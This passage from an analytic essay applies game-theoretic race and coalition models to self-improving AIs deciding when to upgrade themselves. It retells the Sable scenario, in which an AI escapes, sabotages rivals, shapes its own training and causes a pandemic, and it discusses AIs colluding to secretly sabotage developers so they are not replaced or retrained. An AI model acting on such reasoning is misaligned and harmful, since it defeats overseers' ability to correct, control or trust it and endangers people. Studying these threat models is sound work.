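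A leader that is only one step ahead still has reason to hurry. Suppose the patent is worth 100, the slow pace costs 5 per period and the fast pace costs 15. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower knew the leader would go slowly, it would go fast and catch up, but if it knew the leader would go fast, it would give up. The leader would then have wasted money by going fast. In equilibrium, the leader goes fast 70 percent of the time, even though the follower drops out 80 percent of the time.

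In this example, the lead must be slightly larger than the progress a rival can make before it is noticed. If firms learn of each other's progress twice as quickly, a lead half as large is enough. An agent that wants to test its upgrades without pressure from rivals may therefore do better to improve its monitoring of them than to get further ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly argues that a lead gives its holder time to respond to a secret breach of an AI agreement, because the follower must first catch up. A follower that depends little on ideas spreading from the leader catches up faster.

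These results call for caution for two reasons. First, the leader in the secret-sprint example keeps moving at the cheap pace, and the follower gives up because it expects the leader to finish. A leader that paused indefinitely would give its rival a reason to come back. Second, the follower quits because research costs more than it expects to win, but an AI that expects its rival to destroy it has little use for the money it would save by quitting.

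Economists disagree about whether leaders relax. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) models a two-stage race in which the leader does more research than the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level. The follower still has some chance of catching up, which gives the leader a reason to finish quickly. A lead that discourages the follower but leaves it in the race can therefore make the leader work harder.

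### Who gambles?

A player can also respond to its position by choosing how risky its projects are. Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* models two players who can change how unpredictable their progress is, but not its average speed. Patient players choose safety when they are far enough ahead and risk when they are far enough behind. A follower on course to lose has much to gain from a lucky result and little to lose from an unlucky one, and the opposite is true for the leader. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* gives similar advice for contests in general.

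Followers also have a reason to try something different from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) describes a follower that picks a less promising line of research because its results are less closely tied to the leader's. Suppose the best method works 60 percent of the time. If both players use it and always succeed or fail together, the follower never catches up. If the follower instead uses an unrelated method that works only 30 percent of the time, there is a 12 percent chance that it succeeds and the leader fails. The follower then has a chance to catch up, but it makes less progress on average, so the leader's advantage tends to grow.

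A cautious leader can therefore play safe and may still pull further ahead, but in AI the follower's gamble may ruin everyone. An upgrade using a method that nobody else has tested is the kind of gamble that Cabral's follower finds attractive. Participants in the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also made riskier choices when they were behind.

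A cautious leader can also lose its advantage gradually. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race that lasts nine rounds on average, in which a company moves forward by 1 in a safe round and 1.5 in an unsafe one. Over nine rounds, a leader that always plays safe must start more than 4.5 ahead to stay in front of a reckless follower.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* examines the follower's gamble when a failure harms both sides. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology and can deploy it at any time. The technology is completely safe at the highest level of knowledge. Below that level, a more powerful version is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster.

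A follower that is far behind has so little chance of winning that it doesn't deploy. A closer follower may deploy if its enmity is high and its inferior version has a decent chance of success. If it catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Widening a small lead could therefore be a mistake for a leader with a bitter and capable rival, unless the lead becomes large enough to make the rival give up. When enmity is low, the follower waits until it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous.

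The model also suggests that better verification may not always produce more caution. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the enmity is 0.3 and the follower is one level behind. If deploying the most powerful available version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, both states wait until the follower catches up or one of them reaches the safe level. Below about 17 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21 to 16 percent can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements help because the states are already taking as much risk as they can.

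If a leading AI publishes a testing method that makes upgrades somewhat safer, a follower that was afraid to upgrade may now go ahead. The leader might still want to share a method that removes nearly all the risk. Sharing can also be part of a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the leader shares other discoveries if the follower gives up the dangerous technology. When being first is very valuable, this bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

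### When the leader lets its rival catch up

Most of these models give the leader a reason to keep its lead, but Fudenberg and Koh show that a leader can sometimes do better by giving it up. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

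Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed adds 2 to its profit growth, its rival's progress at full speed subtracts 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the pace of safety research, each loses 0.5 of profit growth. If only one slows, it loses 1, because its rival is still moving at full speed.

When the risk is constant once capability passes the safe level, the firms' behavior depends on the rate of disaster. If the rate is below 0.5, they can't sustain a slow pace together. If it is above 1, at least one of them would slow down even against a rival that never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

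Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with a slightly different example, in which risk rises steadily above the safe level. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safe limit, and the follower's is 0.10. With the same lead and technology, the leader's choice depends on what the follower will do. If the follower will slow down once it catches up, the leader slows down now and lets it catch up, and both then stay within the safe limit. If the follower will race forever, the leader races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of less than 2 percent.

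A lead can also be useless if safety research is too far behind. The leader would then have to stop for a long time while what it had already built remained dangerous, so it prefers to keep racing. In this model, an agent's distance from the safe limit can matter more than its distance from its rival.

Secrecy makes the slow pace harder to keep. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a new system, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, the firms can sustain a slow pace only if the delay before a rival finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and his earlier colleagues found something similar. In their result, the sooner a firm learned of its rival's progress, the smaller the lead it needed to discourage that rival.

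### How much do the models agree?

In the earlier example, abandoning all precautions saves six months. Now assume also that the leader learns what its rival is doing after a three-month delay, and that a sprinting rival moves twice as fast as a leader at its normal pace.

- In the Armstrong model, the leader can take full precautions with a lead of six months if the enmity is 1, or three months if it is 0.5.
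- In the secret-sprint model, it needs slightly more than three months, because that is how much the rival could gain before the leader noticed.
- In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no lead is necessary if the disaster risk is high enough and the rival will also slow down.

In the first two, the required lead is roughly the advantage a rival could gain before the leader could respond. This lead is finite and could be a matter of months. The century-long average lead in the timing model was for an agent that could neither speed up in response nor discourage its rival by being visibly ahead. An agent that can do either needs a much shorter lead.

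The models differ most on small leads. In the Armstrong model, any increase in the lead makes the leader safer until it reaches full safety. The follower can win only by matching the leader's score, and it gives up when that would be too dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* and the version with luck, a modest lead can be more dangerous than none, because a desperate follower has more reason to gamble when an early deployment or luck can let it win from behind.

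For a self-improving AI, the second possibility seems more realistic, at least early on. Nobody knows exactly which upgrade will be decisive, and a follower might stumble on a better method. The AI's enmity may also be high, since a rival that wants to turn the galaxy into something else would leave it almost nothing. The leader would then need a lead large enough to cover both the time it wants for its own tests and a lucky gamble by its rival.

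## Does the race for the lead force reckless upgrades?

A secure lead gives an agent time to be careful, but the agent has to get the lead first. If it does so by upgrading itself, it makes those upgrades while its rivals are close, when a delay for testing is most likely to put it behind. The case for restraint then looks circular, because it relies on a lead that the agent may have to get through careless upgrades.

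Suppose an agent needs five hurried upgrades to get well ahead of its rivals, and each carries a 10 percent risk of ruining its goals or competence. The chance that both survive all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. Taking more care afterwards can't raise this figure. Five more upgrades at a 1 percent risk each would lower it to 56 percent. If all ten upgrades had carried a 1 percent risk, the chance would have been 90 percent.

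A series like this can be a bad bet even when each upgrade looks acceptable. Suppose an agent values its rival's success 70 percent as much as its own, and each upgrade carries a 10 percent risk. If one upgrade will settle the contest, the agent should take the risk, because its chance of surviving is 90 percent. If the contest will take five upgrades, it should let the rival win, because its chance of surviving all five is only 59 percent. An agent that always expects the next upgrade to be the last will enter races it should have stayed out of. If it gets through the first two upgrades undamaged, it should carry on, because its chance of surviving the other three is 73 percent.

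The 59 percent depends on the risk staying the same at each upgrade and on failures being independent. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a reason to expect better odds. AI systems about as capable as humans would at first face an alignment problem much like our own, because they could start by building something only slightly more capable than themselves. If each generation were also twice as good at checking the next, so that the risk halved every time, the chance of surviving five upgrades would be 82 percent. If flaws instead became harder to find and the risk rose by 5 percentage points each time, the chance would be 32 percent. Failures may also have a common cause. If there is a 10 percent chance that the agent's method is flawed, and a flawed method would fail at the first upgrade, the other four upgrades add no risk and the chance of surviving all five is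 90 percent.

### Why a leader might have to hurry

A decisive strategic advantage makes losing worse as well as winning better. The runner-up in an ordinary technology race can still sell its product, but if the winner can dominate the world, the loser keeps only what the winner allows. In the timing model, with an overtaking rate of 0.5 a year, lowering the value of a rival's success from 0.5 to 0 raises the risk the agent should accept from 17 to 33 percent.

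The upgrades that would bring the largest strategic advantage may also be the most dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence because the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. They point out that this would happen only if superintelligence undermined nuclear deterrence and increased military capability too quickly for rivals to keep pace. But the risk of losing control is also, in theory, highest when capability grows very rapidly. They are writing about states, but an AI would have a similar problem with its own successor, since tests on a familiar system reveal less about a new one when the jump between them is large.

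A leader may also risk being attacked. Katzke and Futerman argue that a nuclear power might strike a rival's data centres and chip factories if it expected the rival's superintelligence to make its own deterrent useless. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited, but it would have to act before the project succeeded. The leader avoids this danger only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or think they can still win. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible for a project of this size, and rivals will believe they can win only if the race is close. A large and visible lead might therefore provoke an attack.

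The threat of attack shortens the time a leader can spend on testing. Suppose rivals' own progress would let them overtake the agent at a rate of 0.1 a year, and its visible lead adds a further risk, at a rate of 0.4 a year, of an attack that would end its chances, for a total of 0.5. With an initial risk of 50 percent, a T of one year and an r of 0, the agent should upgrade after 5 months at a 33 percent risk. Without the threat of attack, it should upgrade after 20 months at a 9 percent risk.

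*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids aggressively for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project by secretly degrading its training runs or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. They have reason to do this whether they expect the state to succeed or to lose control of what it builds. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this position, because sabotage is relatively easy. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

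The threat of sabotage could also slow the race, since a state has good reason not to sprint if it expects to lose its data centres for doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff could be stable if states agreed on how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and gave each other some view of the work inside. But deterrence works only if rivals can recognise a sprint in time. If they are slow to notice, a quick, secret project is safer from them than a slow, well-tested one. Sabotage might also raise the upgrade risk directly, because a rival that can degrade a training run might also be able to change the goals the successor learns.

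A careful agent's chances in such a contest depend on what its rivals would do if it held back. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world with many AIs capable of recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The first to attack probably wins, by hiding while it rapidly improves its intelligence and weapons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do. Katzke and Futerman think states are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the others to. An agent in a trust dilemma hurries because it distrusts its rivals, so evidence that they are holding back could make it slow down, whereas it would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma.

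### Selection against careful agents

A reckless upgrade could happen even if almost every agent is careful. A commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025) imagines 100 AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build a more capable successor because it probably wouldn't serve their goals. The remaining agent builds one because it either doesn't care about this or wrongly believes that its successor will serve its goals. If each agent has an independent 1 percent chance of being careless or mistaken in this way, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the 100 will be.

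KvmanThinking replied that an agent with any goals at all would care whether its successor pursued them. The commenter answered that today's AI agents, if asked to speed up a piece of code, will rewrite and test it but are very unlikely to ask whether somebody will use it to train an AI that competes with them. This seems right about present systems, which can be good at improving AI without having lasting goals. But building the successor doesn't guarantee winning, because the other 99 agents may together be strong enough to contain the successor, particularly if it is only slightly more capable than they are.

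A more general reason to expect careful agents to lose ground over many generations is that checking successors slows growth. An AI that loves books could copy whatever strategy is winning, such as building chip factories for a century, and build libraries afterwards, but only if it still loves books by then. It therefore has to check that every successor keeps this goal. An agent that is happy for any successor of its own to hold power can skip these checks. Suppose skipping them lets it double its resources every year, while the book lover multiplies its own by 1.8. If both start with the same resources, the less careful agent and its successors will have nearly three times as much after ten years.

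However, not every kind of care would be a competitive disadvantage. If an upgrade makes an agent's successors less competent, rivals overtake them, but an upgrade that changes their goals may leave them as strong as before. So the likely winners would test thoroughly whether a successor works and spend much less effort checking whether it has the same goals. They probably wouldn't ignore goals completely, because an agent whose successors resemble it passes on more of whatever made it successful.

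The amount of care that best helps an agent win would also depend on its circumstances. When a new kind of mind design promises large gains, agents that try it immediately can gain the most, but nobody yet knows how to check it. Once there is little left to gain, an agent gives up less by keeping its goals stable.

This selection would stop, or never start, if one system pulled far ahead of the others and settled its goals early. It would also stop if AIs could build successors that share their goals exactly without using many resources. An economy of competing AIs could then grow enormously and keep its original mix of goals. Current verification methods are far from guaranteeing that successors share those goals, so this possibility isn't yet a reason to dismiss the selection argument. But selection takes time. If two or three contenders settle the race for the lead in five upgrades, the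 outcome depends much more on their decisions than on any long-run tendency.

### Taking the lead first

The circularity disappears if an AI can get a secure lead without any upgrade that endangers its goals. It could run more copies of itself, which carries little risk to its goals, or acquire computers, money and human allies.

KvmanThinking argues that an AI would find it easier to take over the world without upgrading itself first. To make itself smarter while keeping its values, it would probably have to do a great deal of difficult philosophy and introspection, and an AI clever enough for that may already be clever enough to take over. Another participant agrees and expects AIs to be able to take over before they can build a more powerful AI that perfectly shares their values.

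Rivals make it less clear whether takeover or safe self-improvement is harder. Takeover gets harder as the other AIs and human defences resisting it improve, but aligning a successor doesn't get harder just because a rival has become stronger. A lone frontrunner may therefore find takeover easier than safe self-improvement, while one of several equally capable AIs may find it harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about a lone frontrunner in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights and escapes. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable then tries to improve itself but discovers that it has its own alignment problem. Gradient descent, the usual way to adjust a model's weights in training, would change its goals, and it isn't yet intelligent enough to redesign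 itself by hand while preserving those goals. Sable therefore delays for the reason Salib's argument would predict, though it has no secure lead at this point.

Sable spends the delay gaining power. It replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, with weights of its own design, and the public starts using the altered model. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini work as remote freelancers, run scams, befriend isolated people and supply tools to criminals, while Sable influences lobbyists. Three months later, Sable is mainly concerned with competing AIs. It corrupts rival companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips, though it can't reach some military laboratories. It then causes a pandemic that makes people dependent on its help.

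Sable does not fully understand how its own mind works until three years after leaving the laboratory. By then it has become the dominant power on Earth without retraining itself. It then writes a more intelligent version of itself with the same memories and preferences, repeats the process, and soon becomes a superintelligence. Sable also slows its rivals down, which can help as much as speeding up. In the timing model, an agent that reduces its rivals' overtaking rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises its chance of success from 54 to 77 percent.

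Even Sable accepts some upgrades. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which Sable builds versions of itself that are smarter in narrow fields but "lobotomized" so that they follow orders. Sable uses one that specialises in biomedicine to design the virus. Sable can accept these upgrades because it limits what the new versions can want or do.

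A much less careful change happens at the very beginning. During a 16-hour test on 200,000 chips, Sable develops a new way of thinking that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise. Sable doesn't verify this change first, and according to SuperSummary, the change weakens its inhibitions against escaping. An AI may become cautious about its goals only after they have already shifted.

### How far the story can be trusted

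The Sable story shows that restraint before a lead is coherent, but not that it is likely. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they included the delay to make the scenario especially slow and comprehensible, not as a forecast. They also call it entirely plausible that Galvanic would tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible and that superintelligence would easily follow. When AI in Context, a video series from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story, it had Sable fine-tune its own weights instead, partly to make Sable more like current systems, and the plot still works.

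Sable also has no equal. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives two reasons. A story about several factions of AIs would be harder to write, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a lone frontrunner is realistic. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a human at Go, and ChatGPT were basically alone in their class when they appeared. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that somewhere above present AI is a threshold, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, where a small difference has enormous effects. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones but explodes if it produces 1.02.

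If there is such a threshold, the first AI to cross it could gain a large lead in one step. Its developers would probably have taken it across by ordinary training, so it wouldn't need to rush to upgrade itself and could be careful from the start. If there isn't one, several AIs are likely to advance together, and an AI that put off improving itself for three years would probably fall behind. The number of AIs therefore matters a great deal to whether they can delay improving themselves, although Yudkowsky and Soares say it hardly matters to humans whether one AI or many take over.

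Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that gaining power would go so smoothly. Better security could have stopped Sable from stealing its weights, and cheap language models could monitor an AI's memories and messages for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence exists, billions of other capable AI agents may also exist, and some might resist it. Kraus finds it implausible that a company whose AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, would do no real safety testing, and that nobody would ever suspect an AI of causing the plague.

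### When low-risk growth is enough

More copies and more computers let an AI do more of what it can already do. Whether that is enough to win the race without reckless upgrades depends on how much faster a rival can advance by taking risks, and how soon the AI can stop that rival.

Suppose a careful AI begins with ten times its rival's capability and safely triples its own every year. The rival makes one risky upgrade a year, each multiplying its capability by ten. If the upgrades work, the rival catches up when 10 × 3ᵗ = 10ᵗ, after about 1.9 years, so safe growth alone only delays being overtaken. But if the careful AI uses that time to test an upgrade, it can cut a 50 percent risk to about 7 percent when T is one year. It could also use the time to disable the rival, as Sable tries to do, or hope that one of the rival's upgrades fails.

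The result in this example depends heavily on the initial advantage. If the two AIs start level, the careful one falls behind as soon as its rival's first upgrade succeeds, despite its own safe growth. But if no method can increase capability tenfold in a year, or if extra capability brings little extra power, the AI with more computers and allies may stay ahead for good.

Safe growth also has practical limits. The escaped Sable first runs on 2,000 chips, 1 percent of what Galvanic used for the overnight test. It later gets much more computing power because millions of people choose to run Sable-mini. An AI that had to steal or rent every chip would grow more slowly and be easier to notice. A company or state that controls its own data centres needs less secrecy, but its rivals can see it growing and may prepare an attack.

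The rival's own upgrades may also fail. With a 10 percent risk at each step, it has a 19 percent chance of at least one failure in two upgrades. This helps the careful AI only if the failure makes the rival less capable, because a rival whose goals have changed can still compete for the lead.

### When developers do the upgrading

People still decide when to build the next model. A participant in KvmanThinking's discussion expects that if a model becomes able to help build its successor, its makers will use it regardless of its preferences. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's account of how its researchers use coding agents. He says use of these agents grew rapidly there in 2026, as it did almost everywhere else.

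An AI in this position faces a deadline even if it has no rivals. Suppose its developers retrain it every six months, and each round has a 10 percent chance of changing its goals. Over two years, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one round changes them. Developers can also replace it with a different model. Both possibilities play the same role as an overtaking rate, since either may end the AI's chances while it waits.

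An AI could try to influence an upgrade it can't refuse. On the night of the test, Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day on its answers to mathematical problems. It solves some of them while repeating the thoughts it wants future versions to have, so that the training strengthens those thoughts along with its mathematical skill. Sable does this to protect its plans rather than to become more capable, and it makes the upgrade less dangerous to its goals. This takes a precise understanding of how training will change the model, and a mistake could strengthen the wrong thoughts.

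Escaping would protect one copy from retraining, but the developers would keep improving the version they still had. That version could become a rival with different goals and better hardware. Sable avoids this by controlling what Galvanic releases next.

So human competition can force reckless upgrades on an AI that would have waited. It may also filter out AIs that hesitate. If a model openly stalls when asked to work on its successor, its developers have a reason to retrain it or use another, and the remaining models will be the ones that cooperate. Developers may welcome this, because they don't want an AI to protect its present goals from correction. Separately, they risk rushing past their own safety checks as well as the AI's.

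### Would a damaged agent notice or care?

An agent that loses competence in an upgrade still wants what it wanted before, so it has a reason to repair the damage. It may notice that its plans fail more often or that rivals are catching up. But if the upgrade harmed its judgment, it may blame bad luck, and it has little time to investigate during a race.

An agent whose goals have changed may know about the change and not mind. It could read its predecessor's records, see that it once loved books, and feel no more need to restore that goal than most adults do to recover their childhood ambitions. The earlier version may even approve the change. If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that starts with something like curiosity and decides, on reflection, to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. An observer might think the AI had lost something valuable, but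 if the AI endorsed the change beforehand, it would not count the loss as damage when estimating its upgrade risk.

Some AIs may not have settled goals for early upgrades to damage. *Early stage goal-directednesss* suggests that an early system like Sable could have several half-formed goals that might settle in different ways, much as a person can want both to eat ice cream and to lose weight. If an AI's goals settle only after the third of its five hurried upgrades, only the last two put those goals at risk, and the goals have an 81 percent chance of surviving both. But the first three upgrades may have influenced which goals it settled on. An AI that spent that period racing could easily come to value growth or winning for its own sake.

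This makes it hard to judge afterwards whether a race was reckless. If 100 agents each made five upgrades, each with a 10 percent risk of changing the agent's goals, about 41 would finish with goals they didn't start with. Most of those 41 would probably be content, as long as they were still competent. Any that gained a secure lead could then test later upgrades as carefully as it liked, but it would be protecting its new goals rather than the ones it had when it entered the race.

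## Can a coalition gain the same freedom?

An agent that can't outpace its rivals might be able to join them instead. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for a coalition, and if a coalition included everyone able to make a decisive upgrade, no outsider could overtake it. Its members could then test each upgrade as slowly as a dominant AI could, without anyone first having to win a race by rushing upgrades. But each member would have to resist the temptation to upgrade alone.

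### Two games

Suppose two AIs can each upgrade now or hold back until they have tested an upgrade together. Joint testing removes all risk of failure, and they then share the benefits, which is worth 0.7 to each, compared with 1 for winning alone. If only one upgrades now, it wins alone unless the upgrade fails. If both upgrade now, each is equally likely to finish first. A failed upgrade ruins both AIs. Ruin and defeat are each worth 0.

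With a 10 percent risk of failure, the payoffs are as follows (the first AI's payoff comes first).

| | Second AI holds back | Second AI upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| First AI holds back | 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0.9 |
| First AI upgrades | 0.9, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Whatever the second AI does, the first does better by upgrading. It gets 0.9 instead of 0.7 if the second holds back, and 0.45 instead of 0 if the second upgrades too. The second AI is in the same position, so both upgrade and get 0.45, although both would get 0.7 if they both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back gives neither AI a reason to do so unless breaking the promise is penalized.

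With a 40 percent risk, the payoffs change.

| | Second AI holds back | Second AI upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| First AI holds back | 0.7, 0.7 | 0, 0.6 |
| First AI upgrades | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Now an AI does best by holding back if the other does, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, but it should still upgrade if the other upgrades. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the same game.

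The two tables differ only in the upgrade risk. An AI's preference switches at a risk of 30 percent, where 1 − p = 0.7. Above that, it would rather share a safe success than gamble on winning alone. Even then, at a risk of 40 percent, it should hold back only if it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will too. At a risk of 60 percent, it needs to be only 40 percent sure.

Both AIs must believe the risk is high. If one puts it at 40 percent and the other at 10, the more optimistic AI will upgrade, and the other should upgrade too if it expects this. An AI that wants restraint therefore has a reason to share evidence of danger with its rivals.

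Salib suspects that human AI development may also be a stag hunt. In one stable outcome, everybody builds AI as a defence against everybody else's, and in the other, nobody builds it. He adds that people would find even this game hard to resolve.

### Why AIs might keep an agreement better than people

Salib thinks AIs could coordinate better than laboratories, partly because there may be so few of them. In 2024 he guessed that several dozen laboratories could make new breakthroughs in machine learning. They had different incentives, and many faced restrictions on talking to each other. He knew of no AI that could improve itself. The first one would have no others to coordinate with, and perhaps only a few would follow closely.

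A small coalition can hold together much more easily than a large one. Suppose each member is 95 percent likely to keep its promise, independently of the others, and each needs to be 75 percent sure that all the others will. In a group of six, the chance that the other five all keep their promises is 77 percent, so the agreement can hold. Adding a seventh member lowers the chance to 74 percent, and the agreement fails.

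An AI may also face an exact copy of itself. If both copies have the same information, they will make the same choice, so in the prisoner's dilemma above either both get 0.7 or both get 0.45. Some decision theorists would still tell each copy to upgrade, since its choice doesn't cause the other's. Copies that have worked on different tasks may no longer think alike, and an AI's most dangerous rival is probably one that somebody else built.

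Salib's other suggestion is that AIs could show each other their code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what this could achieve in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, each player hands over a program, which reads the other player's program and then makes the move. Suppose the first AI in the prisoner's dilemma hands over this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, hold back. Otherwise, upgrade.*

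If the second AI hands over the same program, each program finds an exact match, both hold back, and each AI gets 0.7. If the second AI hands over anything else, the texts differ and the first program upgrades, so the second AI gets 0.45 at best. Neither AI can gain by switching programs, so mutual restraint is stable even though the AIs play a prisoner's dilemma only once and don't trust each other.

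This program is brittle, because a single extra space in the other program's text would make it upgrade. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program, which holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back. Löb's theorem, which also prevents an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, keeps two such programs from waiting for each other forever. Let S be the statement that both programs hold back. If there is a proof of S, each program will find it and hold back, so S will be true. The formal system that the programs use can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove S. Both programs find the proof and hold back, even if their texts are quite different.

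### When the code is a neural network

These programs work because their code is simple enough to analyse. Salib notes that an AI might find it very hard to understand another AI's code, and present neural networks are certainly hard to understand. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports Amodei's view that methods for looking inside models remain limited. Two AIs could check whether their weights are identical without understanding them, but this would only identify copies. Each would also have to know that the other was running the weights it had shown.

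In Salib's argument, AIs hold back because they can't tell what goals a successor would have. But if they could read a rival's network well enough to trust it, they could probably read a successor's too, and would have less reason to hold back. Predicting one decision may be easier than checking every goal, so there could be a period when AIs can do the first but not the second. Even if they couldn't read each other's networks, they could also give control of their computers to a simple shared program that they could read, and have it block large training runs.

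An agreement among AIs could also be bad for humans. People would probably go on building stronger systems, and Salib suggests that the AIs might work together to stop them. The AIs could corrupt training data, add bugs, damage hardware, or produce false results that lead researchers into dead ends. They would also have a selfish motive, because developers tend to stop running models they have replaced. Salib points out that the sabotage might save humans from destroying themselves with superintelligence. But AIs would be secretly sabotaging their developers' work, and the developers could not be sure that only dangerous upgrades would be affected.

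### Catching a cheat in time

If the members can't read each other's minds, they have to watch what the others do. Suppose a secret upgrade takes six months to give a member a lead that the others can't overturn, and the others need one month to respond. They then have five months to notice. If they notice in time, they upgrade as well, and in the prisoner's dilemma above the cheat gets about 0.45. If they don't, it gets 0.9. With a probability y of noticing in time, cheating is worse than holding back if

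0.9 − 0.45y < 0.7, which gives y > 0.44

If the coalition discovers violations at a constant rate, it can deter cheating as long as discovery takes no more than 8.5 months on average. If progress becomes twice as fast, a secret upgrade brings a benefit after three months. The other members then have only two months to notice, and the average delay must be below 3.4 months. Monitoring that is barely sufficient today may therefore fail to deter cheating when AI development speeds up.

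Deterring a member that calculates correctly is also easier than having a secure lead. If the coalition takes 8.5 months on average to notice a violation, it notices more than half of them too late. A member that underestimates the upgrade risk, or overestimates its chance of going undetected until it is too late to stop it, may still cheat and win. To catch 95 percent of violations in time, the coalition has to notice them within about seven weeks on average.

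In the timing model, the rate of successful cheating acts as an overtaking rate. Suppose a coalition has five members, each with a 2 percent chance per year of attempting a secret upgrade. With the 8.5-month delay, the overtaking rate is about 0.056 a year. If the initial risk is 50 percent, T is one year and r is 0, the coalition should upgrade after 2.3 years, when the risk has fallen to 5 percent. With the seven-week delay, the overtaking rate is 0.005 a year, and the coalition can test for 4.6 years and reduce the risk to 0.5 percent. So a coalition has a secure lead only if it can detect cheating and respond before the cheating succeeds.

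### Outsiders and shares

A coalition can also lose to an AI that never joined. Salib expects that even if the first few self-improving AIs agreed to hold back, humans would keep making new ones, and the agreement might break down as their number grew. The coalition would have to admit each newcomer, stop it or stay ahead of it. It couldn't stay ahead for long if it stopped advancing to run tests.

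The members also have to decide whose goals the successor will serve. The value of 0.7 for sharing assumed a generous settlement. If five AIs divide the world's resources equally, and each values resources in proportion to their quantity, sharing is worth only 0.2 to each. The game then remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk from a hurried upgrade exceeds 80 percent. An AI that could satisfy most of its goals with a fifth of the resources would find sharing nearly as good as winning. A coalition of AIs with modest goals should therefore be much more stable than a coalition of AIs that each want to make as many paper clips as possible.

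Even after the coalition's members agree on shares, each has a reason to bias the successor slightly in its own favour, and each will want to inspect it for hidden changes made by the others. This could delay the upgrade for years, but it could also make the inspection better than a single dominant AI could manage, because AIs of different designs are less likely to share blind spots than copies of one AI.

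### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies tried to start something like a coalition. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on July 28. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. According to experts cited by Nolan, the companies wanted a neutral party to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold all of them to the same rules.

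Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks defeat. A stag hunt carries the same risk, but in a stag hunt a company would slow down if it were sure that the others had, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing. The signatories' interest in verification suggests that many of them think their own companies would slow down if they were sure that the others had.

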